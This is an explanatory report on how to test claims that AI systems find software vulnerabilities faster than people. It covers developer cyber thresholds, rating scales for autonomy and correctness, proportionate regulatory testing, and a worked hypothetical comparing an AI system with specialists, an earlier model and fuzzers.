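The large developers' safety frameworks set cyber thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards before release. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches the Critical level if it can build working zero-day exploits for many well-defended systems without human help. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set a threshold for models that could enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks.

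These definitions imply a comparison but don't specify one. To tell whether a model removes a bottleneck, evaluators have to know how fast attackers can work without it. OpenAI's High level for biology measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, but the company's cyber levels name no such reference point. Lbath and colleagues add that developers assess their cyber thresholds mostly through internal evaluations.

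A human baseline matters when a threshold concerns how much a model adds to what attackers already have. Some other thresholds don't need one. For example, if a model can break into hardened systems unaided and anyone can use it cheaply, the danger doesn't depend on whether an expert could have done the same in a week. A raw count of bugs is poor evidence for either kind of threshold.

### Scales for autonomy, correctness and evidence

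To make capability claims comparable, Lbath and colleagues, three of whom work at the US standards agency NIST, propose rating each claim on four scales: autonomy, correctness, evidence and access. The autonomy scale is adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing in the task |
| A1 | Advise a person, who performs every action |
| A2 | Perform specific steps that a person sets out |
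| A3 | Plan and run the whole task, with a person preparing the target or helping when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Complete the task on a given target without help |
| A5 | Choose its own targets and work across many of them for long periods |

Correctness is the share of delivered results that hold up, which is less than half at C0 and more than half at C1. At C2, results hold up as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten if nobody has published an expert rate. C3 means the same precision in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. The evidence grades are E1 for a developer's own report, E2 for a report with details that others can check, and E3 for independent confirmation. The access tiers run from T1, for systems available only within the organisation that built them, to T4, for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Mythos Preview reached A4 and C3 in May 2026,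 largely because of the 90.6%.

These ratings help compare claims, but even the highest is not a baseline. A system that reports ten flaws, nine of them real, earns C2 whether it took an hour or a year, and whether a person would have found two flaws in that time or fifty. Lbath and colleagues reasonably chose precision because nobody knows how many flaws a system misses in real software, but this means "expert" describes how reliable the reports are, not how many flaws the system found.

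Precision also depends on whether duplicates count as correct. Lbath and colleagues counted 72% of XBOW's 886 bug bounty reports as genuine, while the companies running the bounties had accepted only 49%. The difference is duplicates, which report real bugs that were already known.

### How much testing is proportionate

A full baseline costs money, and regulators can't demand unlimited testing. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, and EU law requires these demands to be proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) divide proportionality into three tests in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. An evaluation must be suitable, meaning it gives enough information about the risk. It must be necessary, meaning no less burdensome evaluation would be equally informative. And its burden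 must not clearly outweigh its benefit.

Their example is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source code. They compare three benchmarks. HonestCyberEval is cheap and directs the model to code containing planted flaws, so failure is informative but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is more realistic but takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers many more flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could start with the cheap test and ask for a harder one only if the model passes.

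The same argument applies to baselines. There is little reason to hire specialists for a comparison if a model finds nothing in real software that a fuzzer doesn't. The cost is much easier to justify if a developer says its model outperforms experts, or if a release decision depends on whether it does. Mougan and colleagues leave open how to weigh information against burden, so it is easier to use their tests to rank designs than to decide how much information is enough.

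### A baseline, step by step

In a hypothetical example, the maintainers of a file-archive library confirmed 24 vulnerabilities last year. A developer's AI system then reports 12 in two weeks. At last year's rate, people would find 0.92 vulnerabilities in two weeks (24 × 2/52), so the developer could claim that its system works 13 times as fast as people. A better-designed comparison would test how much of that speedup is real.

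Before any search, the developer writes down how it picks targets and records the exact version of each, so that the same flaws are there for every searcher to find. It also has to list every target, including those where it found nothing. If it searched 50 libraries and reported only the one with 12 finds, the ratio of 13 would mostly reflect that choice. In this example, the plan covers version 4.2 of one library.

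Both counts need the same unit and the same severity rule. The developer counts one vulnerability for each flaw that programmers could fix separately, and applies this rule to last year's 24 vulnerabilities too. The library's maintainers decide severity, as they did for the earlier flaws. Nobody outside the developer has confirmed the 12 reports, so they are not yet comparable with the 24.

Before the search, the developer publishes an expected count with a 95% interval. In this case it expects 0.92 finds in a fortnight. The interval would be 0 to 3 if finds arrived independently, but past finds came in clumps, so the developer uses a negative binomial model with α = 1, which widens the interval to 0 to 5. The baseline year should be the most recent one.

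Each arm of the comparison gets $12,000 and the same version of the code, and no results are shared between arms. The AI system makes 600 runs at $20 each. An earlier public model gets the same budget. Three specialists who agree to work without AI spend 40 hours each at $100 an hour. Fuzzers get 240,000 core-hours at five cents each. The developer also records how long its staff spent setting up each arm.

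**Outsiders confirm the findings.** Reviewers check every report without knowing which arm it came from. If there are too many, they check a random sample from each severity level, which would have avoided the gap in the Glasswing figures. They confirm nine of the AI system's 12 reports as vulnerabilities. Of the other three, two are ordinary bugs and one is documented behaviour.

| Arm | Reports | Confirmed | Shared with the AI system |
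|---|---|---|---|
| New AI system | 12 | 9 | |
| Earlier public model | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Three specialists | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Fuzzers | 3 | 1 | 1 |

**A capability report should log failed runs.** Most of the 600 runs found nothing, and counting them raises the cost of finding each confirmed vulnerability from $20 to about $1,300. The log should also include rejected candidates. Ramachandran and colleagues did this on a small scale in their audit of mobile-network software, where one search pattern gave 89 matches and 45 confirmed instances of the same defect.

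For the next six months, the developer records the flaws that others report in version 4.2. Outsiders independently report two of the nine flaws before the fixes ship, plus seven that the AI system missed. Real data of this kind already exist. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that Aisle had found and fixed first.

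The AI system's nine confirmed vulnerabilities are 9.8 times the expected number and well outside the interval. But the specialists found five, which is 5.4 times the expected number, so much of the increase came from searching the library hard, which nobody had done the year before. The AI system found 1.8 times as many as the specialists. If the two were equally good, chance would give the AI a lead at least this large about one time in five. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.5 to 7.

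The two shared flaws would also allow a capture-recapture estimate of about 22 flaws in total, though such a small overlap would make the estimate very rough.

The developer may fairly print this:

> Our system found nine confirmed vulnerabilities in version 4.2 of the library in two weeks, at a search cost of $12,000. At last year's rate, we would have expected about one in that time (95% interval 0 to 5). Three specialists working without AI found five at the same cost, and the difference between five and nine could be due to chance. Four of the nine did not appear in any other search.

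The report should not state that its system is "13 times as fast as people", or use results from one library to give a rate for other software. When the follow-up ends, the report should add that others have since found seven flaws its system missed.

### Costs and objections

AI developers can't describe unpatched flaws, and more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model. This is a good reason to withhold details, but not counts, costs or expected discovery rates. If naming a fragile project would attract attackers, the developer can report the project's size, age and past discovery rate, and name it later.

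For each finding, Anthropic already publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full details, including the project, code version, location and severity. Nobody can work back from the hash to the flaw, but anyone can later check that the details match. A developer could publish a hash of its search plan in the same way. However, a hash only proves what somebody knew as of the day outsiders could first see it. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and it can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. Garrity found that Anthropic's ledger of hashes had received only two bulk updates in its first months.

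Anthropic says that human review already limits how fast it can report flaws, and a comparison arm would take experts away from that backlog. But the specialists in the example also found three real vulnerabilities that the AI missed, so their work has value beyond the comparison. Ten libraries with the same results would narrow the ratio's interval to about 1.3 to 2.5, if finds were independent. The human arm would cost $120,000, which is not high by the standards of these programmes. Finding enough specialists willing to work without AI for a total of 30 person-weeks may be harder than paying them. If they use public AI tools, the developer should say so and treat the result as a different baseline. Either way, the developer should describe the participants as fully as the ARTEMIS study did.

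Some maintainers have a stronger complaint and have asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they need more time to write patches. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. In the example, four arms searching one library produce 35 reports, which cover 14 distinct vulnerabilities. The reviewers should merge duplicates before anyone contacts the maintainers, then send one list with proposed fixes. The developer should also get the maintainers' consent first, as Patch the Planet does. That limits the study to willing projects, which may be better run than most, but a biased sample is preferable to overwhelming volunteers.

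New models also come out faster than a six-month follow-up can finish. However, specialists and fuzzers can search the frozen version before the model is ready, and the developer can publish the follow-up as an addendum. The developer can reuse the human results for a later model, but only if its training data ends before the flaws and their fixes became public. A model with more recent training data requires a new frozen version and a new human search.

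### A cheaper minimum version

A developer that can't run the full design can still publish most of what a reader needs from its own records:

- every target and version searched, including those with no finds, or a sealed list until the fixes ship
- the number of runs and their total cost, including failures
- the number of reports, how many outsiders checked, how they chose them and how many they confirmed
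- the project's count for the past year in the same unit, with an expected number and interval for the search period
- the result of one cheap comparison arm, either fuzzers or an earlier public model, on the same version with the same budget
- the number of findings that others had already reported or fixed

Only the comparison arm requires another search, and that search needs no specialists. For the archive library, this version would have shown nine confirmed finds, compared with one expected from the background rate and six from the earlier model. The developer could then have claimed a large rise over the background rate and perhaps a modest gain over the earlier model, but nothing about human experts, because the report would not have shown that three specialists could find five.
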